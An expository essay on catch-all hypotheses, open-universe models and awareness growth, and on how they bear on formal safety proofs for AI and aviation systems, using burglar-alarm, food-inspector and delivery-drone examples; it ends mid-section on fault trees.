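# Catch-all hypotheses and open-universe models: can a safety proof cover what its vocabulary does not name?

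## What it means for a model to have a fixed vocabulary

A formal model describes part of the world in mathematics or logic, precisely enough that a person or a computer can derive consequences from it. Engineers write such models of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants, and sometimes prove that nothing dangerous can happen in the model. Some AI researchers want the same kind of proof for AI systems. Such a proof is about the model, and it applies to the world only as far as the model fits the world.

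A model's vocabulary is the set of types, predicates, functions and variables from which its statements are built. Its grammar is that vocabulary together with the fixed rules by which the model generates its possible worlds. A model can fit badly because it is wrong about something its vocabulary covers, or because its vocabulary leaves something out. A weather model with variables for temperature, pressure and humidity may predict tomorrow's temperature incorrectly, but it can't predict tomorrow's football results at all, because no sentence in its language is about football. A proof that the model contains no dangerous event therefore covers only the dangers its vocabulary can express.

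Logicians, statisticians and computer scientists have developed several ways to relax this limit. How much these help a safety proof depends on what a model holds fixed.

### Possible worlds and their probabilities

A possible world is one complete way things could be, as the model describes it. Russell, in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, a 2015 review article, suggests picturing it as a data structure against which one can check the truth of any assertion. In an example he borrows from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three yes-or-no variables describe whether a house is burgled, whether there is an earthquake, and whether the alarm sounds. That makes eight possible worlds. Together they form the sample space, the set of all outcomes to which the model can assign probability. The model gives each world a probability, and the eight probabilities add up to 1. The probability of any statement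 is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true.

Now suppose the alarm sounds. Four of the eight worlds drop out, and the other four match four hypotheses about what happened. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability the hypothesis gives to the evidence. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis afterwards, and to get it one multiplies prior by likelihood and divides by the sum of those products over all the hypotheses. With Russell's numbers it comes out like this:

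| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the alarm | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 0.000006 | 0.9 | 0.0000054 | 0.04% |
| Burglary only | 0.002994 | 0.8 | 0.0023952 | 18.2% |
| Earthquake only | 0.001994 | 0.4 | 0.0007976 | 6.1% |
| Neither | 0.995006 | 0.01 | 0.0099501 | 75.7% |

So the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.3% to about 18%, and most alarms still have neither cause behind them.

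The division in the last step forces the posteriors of the listed hypotheses to add up to 1 whatever the evidence was, so even if all of them are bad, the least bad one can still get a high posterior. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero, while one that the vocabulary can't express has no prior at all.

If a cat sets off the alarm, the event falls in the row "neither", whose 1% alarm rate covers every cause without a variable of its own. The model assigns no probability to the cat itself. If a pipe bursts in the cellar and the alarm stays quiet, the night matches one of the eight worlds (no burglary, no earthquake, no alarm), but that is the same world the model uses for a night when nothing is wrong.

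### Names, objects and Bill's children

Pearl's eight worlds contain three facts and no objects. Modellers need objects to describe a sky full of aircraft, so they turn to first-order logic, whose sentences can name objects, apply functions and predicates to them, and make claims about all or some of them. "Father(William) = Bill" is one such sentence. A possible world must then specify which objects exist, what they are like, and which object each name refers to.

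First-order logic alone does not fix the number of objects. A closed-universe language adds the assumptions that different names refer to different objects (unique names) and that no objects exist except those named in the model (domain closure).

Russell illustrates the difference with an example. A system contains two facts: William's father is Bill, and Junior's father is Bill. How many children does Bill have? In a closed universe he has exactly two, but in an open one he could have any number from one to infinitely many. He could have only one because "William" and "Junior" may refer to the same child, a possibility that the unique names assumption rules out. He could also have more than two, because the facts may not cover all his children, and ruling that out requires domain closure.

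Closing the universe is often sensible. Ordinary databases work this way, and someone who isn't in the payroll table really isn't on the payroll. It also makes the sample space small. With two names and one relation between pairs of objects, there are four ordered pairs. The relation either holds or doesn't for each pair, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible worlds. Russell notes that there are infinitely many without the two assumptions.

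When every object has a name on a finite list, a claim about all objects can be checked by substituting each name in turn. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) describes domain closure this way, as substituting only the names that already occur in the knowledge base. Its method adds a fixed number of generic names to stand for unlisted objects, and the paper includes a proof that this number is enough for the formulas it treats. The generic objects can have only properties for which the knowledge base already has a predicate, so the list of properties stays fixed even though the list of objects is open.

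### The three parts of a safety proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Each has three parts. The world model mathematically describes the AI's environment and how the AI's actions affect it. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves the AI meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

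Their formal definition starts by fixing three sets: the actions A, the world states S and the observations O. A world model is then a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what the AI observes and which state comes next. (If the modellers are sure of the odds, the set contains a single distribution.) A policy is the rule by which the AI chooses actions from what it has observed so far. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. All of this happens inside the three sets. Whatever is not a difference between two members of S or O makes no difference to the result.

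Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover all potential effects that are relevant to the specification. People have to check this, because the verifier takes the world model as an input and has nothing to compare it with. Dalrymple and colleagues don't ask for a complete model of the world, since the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by saying that any strategy for safe AI rests on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these explicit. That is a good reply for assumptions written in the model, which an auditor can read and dispute, but a missing variable isn't written there.

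Aviation has working examples of safety proofs. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close, and regulators have accepted it as a successor to the older system TCAS. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) used avoiding these events as their specification, differential equations for the relative motion of two aircraft as their world model, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X as their verifier. Verifying the system's lookup table directly would have meant going through at least half a trillion cases, so they instead proved that if an instruction meets certain conditions on distance and speed, the pilot who gets it always has a way of flying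 that avoids the near-collision.

### Being wrong on the safe side

No model of another pilot will be exactly right, so it is better for the model to include behaviours the pilot would never show than to omit ones the pilot might. A sound over-approximation allows at least every behaviour the real system can show, so a safety property proved for the model also holds for the system.

Earlier proofs about ACAS X assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, but a real pilot may well do something else. Cleaveland and colleagues replaced this assumption with a game. In one version, the intruder may choose any vertical acceleration below a limit c and change it repeatedly and without warning during the encounter. In another, it can change its horizontal direction within limits. The protected aircraft must have a winning strategy against every choice the intruder is allowed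 to make.

The game uses no probabilities and requires only that the intruder's true acceleration stay below c. The designers of ACAS X did need probabilities to compute its instructions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that they modelled the intruder's acceleration as random, following a bell curve centred on zero. If real pilots manoeuvre harder or more often than the curve implies, probabilities computed from it are inaccurate.

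The model still needs the limit because, as Cleaveland and colleagues point out, nobody can prove an escape from an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable. Their strongest theorem therefore requires that the protected aircraft be able to accelerate at the rate the instruction calls for plus c. The model also now contains manoeuvres that no sane pilot would fly, and a verifier may reject a safe design because of them, which is annoying but not dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way. The world model would hold a set of things a person might do, rather than a prediction of what they will do, and the proof would have to go through for every action in that set.

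All this works on variables the model already has. However high c is set, the model of Cleaveland and colleagues still contains two aircraft and no ground. ACAS X had a similar gap. As Katz and colleagues describe the system, the state behind its vertical instructions has five variables: the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous instruction, and the time left until the aircraft are too close horizontally. Height above the ground isn't one of them, so an optimiser using only these variables cannot penalise a dive at low altitude. The designers knew about the ground, so they were able to add a penalty, outside the optimised model, that holds back instructions to descend when the aircraft is flying low.

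### A drone and its four surprises

One example is a delivery drone that must stay at least 150 metres from every aircraft, which is about the 500 feet of ACAS X. Its model resembles one that Russell gives for radar tracking. In the model, each aircraft has a position and a velocity. An aircraft may or may not produce a blip on each radar sweep, and some blips are false alarms.

In the simplest version, the universe is closed. The model lists two aircraft, A and B, two types, aeroplane and helicopter, and two laws of motion, straight flight and a steady turn, each with a small, bounded wobble. Suppose a verifier has proved that the drone keeps its 150 metres in every possible world of this model. Reality can still differ from any of the four things the model fixes: the aircraft, their possible types, the laws of motion and the bound on the wobble.

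1. The hypotheses about how the world works. Here these are the two laws of motion. Aircraft A stalls and comes down in a tightening spiral, which is neither straight flight nor a steady turn. Something comparable happened over Überlingen in Germany in 2002. The logic of TCAS projected each aircraft's path on the assumption that a pilot would respond to an instruction after five seconds. The pilots of one aircraft followed air traffic control instead, which had told them the opposite, and two aircraft collided. Katz and colleagues count the gap between what happened and the system's internal assumptions as a factor in the accident. Both aircraft were perfectly ordinary objects for the system.

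2. The objects that exist. A third aircraft, C, turns up. It is an aeroplane in straight flight, and the model could describe everything about it if only it were on the list. The word "every" in the specification is no help, because in a closed universe "every aircraft" means A and B.

3. The kinds and properties that objects can have. A balloon drifts into range. It fits neither listed type, so the model has to treat its blips as false alarms or as the work of a very strange helicopter. Aviation has had to deal with this one. Katz and colleagues list balloons, gliders, ultralights and airships among the craft for which researchers built separate encounter models, that is, statistical descriptions of how aircraft behave near one another.

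4. The outcomes that can be recorded. The drone loses power and falls onto a pedestrian. The model has no variable for the pedestrian and none for an injury. All the way down, the drone stays more than 150 metres from A and B, so it meets its specification. It even meets the letter of the demand that the model cover every effect relevant to the specification, since the specification is about distances to aircraft and nothing else. The other three surprises can at least leave a mark in the radar data, such as a blip too many or a track that fits badly. A struck pedestrian leaves none.

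These four overlap somewhat. The balloon is a new object as well as a new kind, and a determined modeller could treat its drifting as a third law of motion for helicopters. The division still distinguishes the devices, because each lets a model extend some of the four and leaves others fixed. A catch-all hypothesis, which claims only that every explicitly stated hypothesis is false, adds an entry to the list of laws without describing any new law. Open-universe languages treat the number of aircraft as uncertain. Nonparametric priors put no limit on the number of categories, which leaves room for the balloon, and priors over programs let a model define new concepts from the ones it started with. The pedestrian is harder to place, because the drone's model lacks both the person and any outcome in which someone gets hurt.

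## Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis and updating it

The first surprise in the drone example was an aircraft whose motion fitted neither of the model's two laws. A modeller who suspects that laws are missing, but can't say which, can still add "none of these" to the list. Statisticians and philosophers have argued for more than sixty years about whether adding it helps.

### Barnard's question

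In *The “catch-all” factor*, an extract from a discussion published in 1962, Barnard raised this problem with Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley. Both were Bayesians, statisticians who give hypotheses probabilities and update them as in the burglar alarm example. The probabilities add up to 1 only if the list of hypotheses includes every one that might explain the data, and nobody can write such a list. An honest statistician would leave room for hypotheses nobody has thought of, but then nobody knows the sum to divide by when updating. Barnard preferred to work with likelihoods alone, since they don't have to add up to a fixed total.

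Savage answered that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of any particular observation given "something else" would be vague, but he thought the probability of "something else" itself was usually very small. His example was the melting point of californium. A list of every possible temperature would still be incomplete, because californium might turn straight into gas or soften gradually as glass does. Savage advised computing the probabilities of the various melting points on the condition that there is one, which leaves the other possibilities out of the calculation.

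Barnard replied by asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". A hypothesis is useful in this kind of reasoning only if it is definite enough to give the data a probability.

Lindley thought the objection was a distraction. He said that every posterior is conditional on nothing new turning up, and that if someone proposes a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, we add it. He reserved a probability for this and called it ε, the letter mathematicians use for small quantities. Barnard remarked that "choice of letter has an emotional significance" and pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1.

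Lindley and Barnard also disagreed about how a conditional probability can be used. Suppose one experiment gives a probability of one third that a penny is fair, given one list of alternatives, and another gives the same probability for a second penny, given a different list. Lindley would have taken bets at 2 to 1 on either. Barnard said this made sense only for someone who knew that the condition was true, meaning that the list contained the right hypothesis. Another participant suggested a conditional bet, which is called off if the condition is false. I think Barnard's position is stronger for safety, because a drone's operator can't call off a flight afterwards because the true law of motion was missing from the list.

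### Taking new hypotheses out of the catch-all

In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony included a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", in his theory of scientific inference. On his account, scientists at any given time compare only the hypotheses that someone has seriously proposed, and the catch-all covers the rest. According to *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016), he suggested giving numerical priors to the proposed hypotheses but not to the catch-all.

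John Earman, another philosopher of science, wrote in 1992 that the catch-all reserves probability for theories that don't exist yet, and that each new theory is "shaven off" from it. If the catch-all holds 10% and the new theory takes 4%, the catch-all keeps 6% and the older theories keep what they had. Similarly, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, a doctor who learns of a newly discovered disease moves it from "some other cause" to the list of possible explanations for a patient's symptoms.

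Earman doubted that this would work for long. Each new theory takes some of the catch-all's probability, so later theories start with less and eventually have hardly any chance. If each new theory took half of what remained of that 10%, the tenth would start with about 0.01%. He also thought that shaving off misdescribes scientific revolutions, which change the space of possibilities itself and not only how it is divided.

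### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn turned these ideas into a formal system they call open-minded Bayesianism. It starts with a fixed sample space Ω of possible measurement results and the set Θ of all probability functions on Ω, that is, every way of distributing probability over those results. A hypothesis is a set of these functions, and in the simplest case it contains only one. For example, "this penny is fair" contains only the function that gives each sequence of n tosses probability 2⁻ⁿ. The system doesn't represent the scientific theory behind a hypothesis, so two theories that give every result the same probability count as one hypothesis.

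If the explicit hypotheses are H₀, H₁ and so on, the catch-all is the part of Θ that none of them contains. This definition of "none of the above" is exact but very broad. For a penny, it includes pennies with any other fixed bias, pennies whose next toss depends on the last one, and pennies certain to produce one particular sequence.

The catch-all gets a prior τ and a likelihood x(E) for the evidence E. Wenmackers and Romeijn insist that τ lies strictly between 0 and 1, but they give neither symbol a value, because the catch-all comes with no theory from which anyone could work one out. The explicit hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ in the proportions they would have had without a catch-all. If pᵢ is the prior that Hᵢ would have on a complete list, and Lᵢ is its likelihood, its posterior is

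P(Hᵢ | E) = (1 − τ) pᵢ Lᵢ / [(1 − τ)(p₀L₀ + p₁L₁ + …) + τ x(E)].

Nobody can evaluate this, since τ and x(E) are unknown. But the posteriors of two explicit hypotheses have the same denominator and the same factor 1 − τ, so both cancel when one divides the first posterior by the second:

P(Hᵢ | E) / P(Hⱼ | E) = pᵢ Lᵢ / pⱼ Lⱼ.

The evidence can therefore still show that one explicit hypothesis is a thousand times more probable than another, but not how probable either is.

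Wenmackers and Romeijn call this the vocal version because it keeps the catch-all in every formula. Their silent version leaves the catch-all out and makes every probability conditional on the truth being among the explicit hypotheses, which is more or less what Lindley recommended. When a new hypothesis is added, a vocal Bayesian splits τ into a prior for that hypothesis and a smaller τ for the new catch-all. She assigns the prior as if the hypothesis had been there from the start, then updates it on all the evidence. A silent Bayesian picks a posterior p for the new hypothesis and multiplies the other posteriors by 1 − p.

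Both procedures preserve the probability ratios among the old hypotheses. In the silent version, though, the evidence does not constrain p, so the agent can give the new hypothesis any probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a hybrid, in which the agent normally uses the silent version but switches to the vocal one whenever a new hypothesis is added.

### The inspector and her test strips

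Their running example is a food inspector who visits a restaurant anonymously. If the kitchen takes the legally required precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of carrying a harmful strain of *Salmonella*. If it doesn't, the chance is 20%. She orders five dishes and tests each with a strip she assumes is perfectly accurate. All five test positive.

The likelihood of that result is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ for a safe kitchen and 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 for an unsafe one. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is unsafe. Yet even an unsafe kitchen would produce that result only once in 3,125 times. The unsafe hypothesis ends up so probable because the result is far less likely under the only alternative.

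The result is so odd on either hypothesis that she thinks of a third. Perhaps the strips were contaminated and would have turned positive whatever she tested. This gives five positives a likelihood of 1. She shaves the new hypothesis off the catch-all, gives all three explicit hypotheses equal priors, and applies the old evidence again:

| Hypothesis | Likelihood of five positives | Posterior with two hypotheses | Posterior with three hypotheses |
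|---|---|---|---|
| Safe kitchen | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00003% | 0.00000001% |
| Unsafe kitchen | 0.00032 | 99.99997% | 0.032% |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | not on the list | 99.968% |

The inspector has changed her mind without testing another dish. She now considers contaminated strips 3,125 times as probable as an unsafe kitchen, and an unsafe kitchen still 3.2 million times as probable as a safe one.

Equal priors give the new hypothesis too much weight, since most inspectors have good reason to trust their strips. But if she gives contamination a prior of only one in a thousand and splits the rest evenly among the other hypotheses, its posterior probability is still 86%.

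All these percentages hold only if the truth is among the three hypotheses. If the catch-all still has a prior of 10% and the other three have equal priors, the probability of contaminated strips stays at 99.97% if the catch-all gives five positives a probability of 0, but falls to 75% if it gives them a probability of 1. Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that their system determines what to believe only on the supposition that the true hypothesis is on the list.

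The example also bears on a puzzle the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Scientists often count facts they have known for years as evidence for a new theory, but a standard Bayesian has already updated on those facts and can't use them again. The retroactive prior lets her count them in the new theory's favour, because it treats the theory as if it had been on the list before the facts came in.

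### The missing likelihood

Barnard's penny is still a problem. If L is the average likelihood of the explicit hypotheses, weighted by their priors, the posterior of the catch-all is

τx / [(1 − τ)L + τx].

Even if someone settles on a value for τ, x could be anything from 0 to 1, and so the formula has no value.

A cautious modeller might assume the worst and set x = 1, which is justified in the sense that Θ contains a function giving probability 1 to exactly the sequence that occurred. If the only explicit hypothesis is that a penny is fair, and the catch-all has a prior of one in a million, then the catch-all's posterior is 0.1% after ten tosses, 34% after 19, 51% after 20 and 99.9% after 30. These figures don't depend on how the penny lands, because the fair-penny hypothesis gives every sequence of 20 tosses the same probability, 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and the same holds for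 any other number of tosses. The modeller would therefore favour the catch-all after 20 tosses even if the penny were perfectly fair.

The modeller picks the perfect function only after seeing the tosses. For 20 tosses there are about a million such functions, one for each possible sequence, and setting x = 1 assumes that the catch-all's whole prior was on the matching one before the first toss. If the prior were spread evenly over all of them, x would be 2⁻²⁰, the same as for the fair penny, and the catch-all would stay at one in a million however long the tossing went on. With x = 0, its probability would fall to zero at the first toss. All three settings are consistent with "something else", and the tosses give no reason to prefer any of them.

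*A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) reviews attempts to supply the missing numbers. It concludes that a prior for the catch-all looks very hard to find in general, and that the likelihood is at least sometimes impossible to find. In one of the more inventive attempts, the philosopher Patrick Maher (1995) referred to future theories by their order of arrival ("the next one", "the one after that") and used virtues such as simplicity to decide how credible they are. That may help with the prior, but a theory's order of arrival and simplicity don't yet determine how probable heads is if the theory is true. Romanovskiy favours the proposal of Wenmackers and Romeijn because it leaves both numbers unspecified. Their proposal is consistent, but it gives only ratios of probabilities, not the probabilities themselves.

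### Newcomers that fit too well

In ordinary Bayesian updating, if the true hypothesis is on the agent's list and has a prior above zero, the agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that, once the true hypothesis is on her list, an open-minded Bayesian keeps this guarantee if only finitely many further hypotheses arrive, but can lose it if they never stop arriving.

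The silent version fails easily. Suppose a penny lands heads 90% of the time, and the agent already has that hypothesis. Every so often, someone proposes a new hypothesis that the next toss is certain to be tails, and the rules allow her to give it a posterior of 15% each time. Her probability for tails is then at least 15% whenever this happens, so it never settles at the true value of 10%.

Sterkenburg and de Heide give a counterexample to the hybrid version, which one would expect to do better because newcomers have to draw on the catch-all's limited prior. They treat τ as a definite number, since a prior of unspecified size would not limit the newcomers. In their example, a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and the newcomers receive a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the catch-all's prior, so it never runs out. But each newcomer is constructed to fit the data, giving probability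 1 to all the tosses so far and then a lopsided prediction for the next.

The arithmetic is the same as with the perfect catch-all. A newcomer that arrives after 20 tosses with a prior of one in a thousand starts ahead of the fair penny by about a thousand to one, and the agent adopts its lopsided prediction. Later tosses reduce its lead, but then another tailored hypothesis arrives. Its prior is half as large, so it needs only one more toss than its predecessor did to gain the same lead. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that such a stream can exist for every possible sequence of tosses, so that the agent's predictions are certain not to converge. Earman had feared that latecomers would get too little probability, but Sterkenburg and de Heide remark that the real danger is that they get too much.

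Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair sets a new hypothesis's likelihood for the past data equal to the probability that the agent herself had given those data as they arrived. The new hypothesis therefore gets no credit for fitting data already seen. Its posterior on entry equals its prior, and only new observations can raise it. They prove that, with this rule and a limited reservoir, the agent's predictions for the next observation converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 once the true hypothesis has been added. They leave open whether the same holds for predictions further ahead.

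In the food inspector example, the two original hypotheses together gave five positives a probability of 0.00016, so the hypothesis that her strips are contaminated now gets that likelihood instead of 1. Under equal priors, its probability starts at one third, and the probability that the kitchen is unsafe is two thirds. She has to order more food. A sixth positive would raise the probability of contaminated strips to 71%, a seventh to 93% and an eighth to 98%. This is a drawback, because in the original story she needed no further dishes, and Wenmackers and Romeijn built their system to explain why that was reasonable.

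For a safety case, the stricter rule seems the better default, since anyone can invent a hypothesis that fits the past. But it makes the agent slow to accept a new hypothesis that is true, which is a problem if the hypothesis describes something dangerous. Under either rule, the guarantee begins only once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. Both papers explicitly cover only how to take in a new hypothesis, not where it comes from or when to look for one.

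### Do the old ratios survive?

The rule that old hypotheses keep their ratios has its own literature, much of it in economics. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø grounded the rule in a theory of rational choice, under the name reverse Bayesianism. In *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), Halpern and Piermont say roughly that if someone aware of two claims becomes aware of a third, the relative likelihood of the first two should not change. Ordinary updating also keeps the ratios among the remaining possibilities, but it removes possibilities instead of adding them.

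The first versions of the theory had no catch-all. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that they left out an agent's beliefs about becoming aware of something new, which Karni and Vierø added only in later work. So one can accept the ratio rule without accepting the catch-all.

Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, considers cases where a new possibility and new evidence arrive together. A patient gives three diseases, A, B and C, the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants and that tests rule out the second. The patient splits C's 1/4 between the variants, say 1/8 each, then eliminates the second and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. He ends with 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. A is still twice as probable as B, but C, which was as probable as B, is now half as probable.

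He need not split C evenly, and a different split would give different results. Piermont's rule restricts the new beliefs only as far as the news bears on possibilities the patient already had in mind. If the news cuts across all of them, the rule allows almost any change of belief, except that anything with probability zero must stay at zero. Piermont compares such news to a paradigm shift, which is close to what Earman thought shaving off could not describe.

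Even in simpler cases, whether the ratios survive can depend on how one describes the old hypotheses. In the inspector's table, the unsafe kitchen stays 3.2 million times as probable as the safe one, as the rule demands. But those two rows now mean "unsafe kitchen, good strips" and "safe kitchen, good strips", and she wanted to know whether the kitchen is safe, whatever the state of the strips. If the strips were contaminated, the five positives are no evidence about that. So if she thought the two kinds of kitchen equally likely beforehand, the ratio between "unsafe" and "safe", as she first understood the words, falls from millions to one to about one to one. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) lists several philosophers who argue that whether the rule holds depends on how one describes the hypotheses, though they draw different conclusions from this.

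The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson reject the rule. Romanovskiy develops two more counterexamples from one of theirs and agrees that the rule has exceptions, but he would keep it as part of a general procedure for revising beliefs because it makes the smallest change a new possibility requires. Halpern and Piermont argue that beliefs may also shift because someone who tells us about a possibility we had overlooked may also be giving us information. If a colleague asks the inspector whether she has checked her strips, the colleague may have heard something about that batch.

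### Is "something else" a proper proposition?

Steele and Stefánsson also object to the catch-all itself. As de Canson reports their view, the agent has no idea how to specify the catch-all's content. They prefer to limit the space of possibilities to those the agent is aware of and to replace it with a larger space when she learns of a new one. They consider a "subjective catch-all" for people who expect to learn of new possibilities, but they don't mean it to cover every remaining logical possibility.

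De Canson defends the catch-all with an example. Someone receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. She has never heard of short stories. In standard probability theory, anyone who assigns a probability to a claim must also assign one to its negation. So if she considers "novel or poems", she already has the claim "neither", even if she never expects to learn of a third genre. "Neither" is an ordinary negation, like "it won't rain". When she hears about short stories, she splits "neither" into "short stories" and "something else". In de Canson's view, all growth of awareness works this way, by dividing more finely a space that was complete from the start.

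De Canson gives counterexamples to the usual complaint that nobody can know anything about a catch-all. If the giver is devoted to experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think that the book is neither a novel nor a collection of poems. A physicist who knows how many successful theories later turned out false has some reason to expect that the current ones will too. Explicit hypotheses can also be just as opaque as a catch-all. A layperson who hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands neither of them any better than "some other theory".

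This is convincing up to a point. "Neither a novel nor poems" is true or false of the book, and the recipient can find out which by unwrapping it. The examples show that a catch-all can sometimes have a sensible prior, but they help less with the likelihood. A recipient who knows the giver's taste can consider "something else" more probable, but still doesn't know how many pages to expect, and Barnard wanted that sort of prediction for his penny. De Canson accepts that some catch-alls are hard to handle and suggests that sets of probabilities may be worth considering in such cases. For the penny, with x anywhere between 0 and 1, the possible posteriors after 20 tosses range from 0 to 51%.

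Newer work has not settled how beliefs should change. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) proposes two separate stages. The agent first revises what she is aware of, then extends her beliefs to the new possibilities. The ratio rule belongs to the second stage, and Roussos argues that we can't define it until we have a theory of the first. For the inspector, the first stage would have to settle what "unsafe kitchen" means once bad strips are a possibility.

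Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that even slight doubt about her own prior can make an agent appear to break the ratio rule. His agent holds several candidate priors and acts on the one in which she has most confidence. When a new possibility arrives, she updates every candidate by the ratio rule, along with her confidence in each. She may then have most confidence in a different candidate, and an observer who sees only the prior she acts on will think that she broke the rule.

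*How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* reaches the most sceptical conclusion. The standard arguments for how to respond to evidence all support the same norms, but when the paper applies them to new possibilities, they support several different norms, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. If that is right, two modellers can add the same new hypothesis to the same model and end up with different probabilities without either having made a mistake.

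### New hypotheses, same outcomes

Every version of the catch-all in Wenmackers and Romeijn's system is a set of probability functions on a fixed sample space Ω. They say that they have not considered changes to the sample space and that such changes are generally more radical than new theories. They leave open whether one could choose Θ and Ω rich enough at the outset for every conceivable change of theory.

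Suppose the drone's sample space consists of all possible radar records. Θ then contains a function that describes the blips of an aircraft in a tightening spiral. It also contains functions that fit the blips of a third aircraft or a drifting balloon, although these functions describe only patterns of blips and don't represent the aircraft or balloon itself. The catch-all covers all these functions before anyone has thought of them, and a modeller can shave one off the catch-all when the radar data look strange enough.

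The pedestrian's injury doesn't show up in the radar data, so no function in Θ gives it a probability, including the functions in the catch-all. The inspector has the same problem because her outcomes are sequences of positives and negatives for one strain of *Salmonella*, and a dish containing some other poison tests negative. Any new hypothesis she takes from the catch-all will only assign probabilities to these sequences, so it can't distinguish that dish from a safe one.

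## How probable is "something else", and what that does to a safety bound

An operator could accept a proof that doesn't cover the injured pedestrian if such events were rare enough. She would need to know the probability that the model is wrong and combine it with what the verifier has proved.

### Combining the two risks

Suppose a verifier has proved that the probability of harm is at most p if the model is right, and let e be the probability that the model is wrong. A model counts as wrong here only if its errors undermine the proof, so a sound over-approximation counts as right.

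If the model is right, which has probability 1 − e, harm has probability at most p. If the model is wrong, the proof gives no information, and harm could have any probability up to 1. Adding the two cases gives

P(harm) ≤ p(1 − e) + e.

With p at one in a billion and e at one in a thousand, the bound is about 0.001000001. A perfect proof, with p = 0, would lower it to 0.001. No proof can lower it below e, so once p is much smaller than e, a better proof is hardly worth the effort.

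Most wrong models don't lead to harm, so the true probability of harm may be far lower. If harm has probability h when the model is wrong, the last term shrinks from e to he. But h is the probability of harm given "something else", which raises the same problem as Barnard's penny. Unless a safety case includes a justification for a smaller value, it has to use h = 1.

### A million steps

A drone makes many decisions, and its model has to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of the bound for this case in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification over n steps in the model, then it meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

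(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A drone that makes one decision a second reaches a million steps in under twelve days. The formula then gives:

| Operation | Steps | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone, twelve days | 1 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| One drone, one year | 32 million | practically 0% | 97% |
| A hundred drones, one year | 3.2 billion | practically 0% | 4% |

These are guaranteed minimums, and the real probability of a safe year may be much higher. But even with an error rate of one in a million per step, the guaranteed minimum after a year is close to zero.

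The formula also requires a slightly stronger assumption than it seems to, which is that ε limits the chance of error at each step given that the model has held so far. If an engineer knows only that each step, taken on its own, has at most that chance of error, the guarantee drops to 1 − nε, which is zero for a million steps at 10⁻⁶. Some errors don't accumulate. If someone has entered the wrong braking distance, the model is wrong at every step, and a single e describes this better than a separate ε for each step.

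Dalrymple and colleagues use the footnote in another reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. That works if someone knows how unreliable the model is, but in the footnote they only suppose that we have reason to believe in some value of ε.

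### Counting failures

The most direct way to find ε is to run the system and count its failures. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, by the same arithmetic as in the table. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the car would need to drive about three million miles without a failure.

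For ε = 10⁻⁹, the same standard requires three billion clean steps. That would take one drone 95 years, but a fleet of a thousand could do it in five weeks, so the test could be feasible for a cheap machine whose failures are tolerable.

The inference assumes that later conditions resemble those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may start driving more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. The count also includes only failures that somebody records, which leaves out the pedestrian. Statisticians can extend such counts to estimate the total probability of categories not yet observed, but these estimates also require data from the conditions that matter. No suitable record exists for a system that nobody has run yet, or for one whose first failure would be a catastrophe, so people usually ask experts instead.

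### What people leave out

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to assess nuclear plants and other systems where accidents are too rare to estimate the risk by counting them. A tree can end in a branch labelled "all other problems", which is a catch-all hypothesis.

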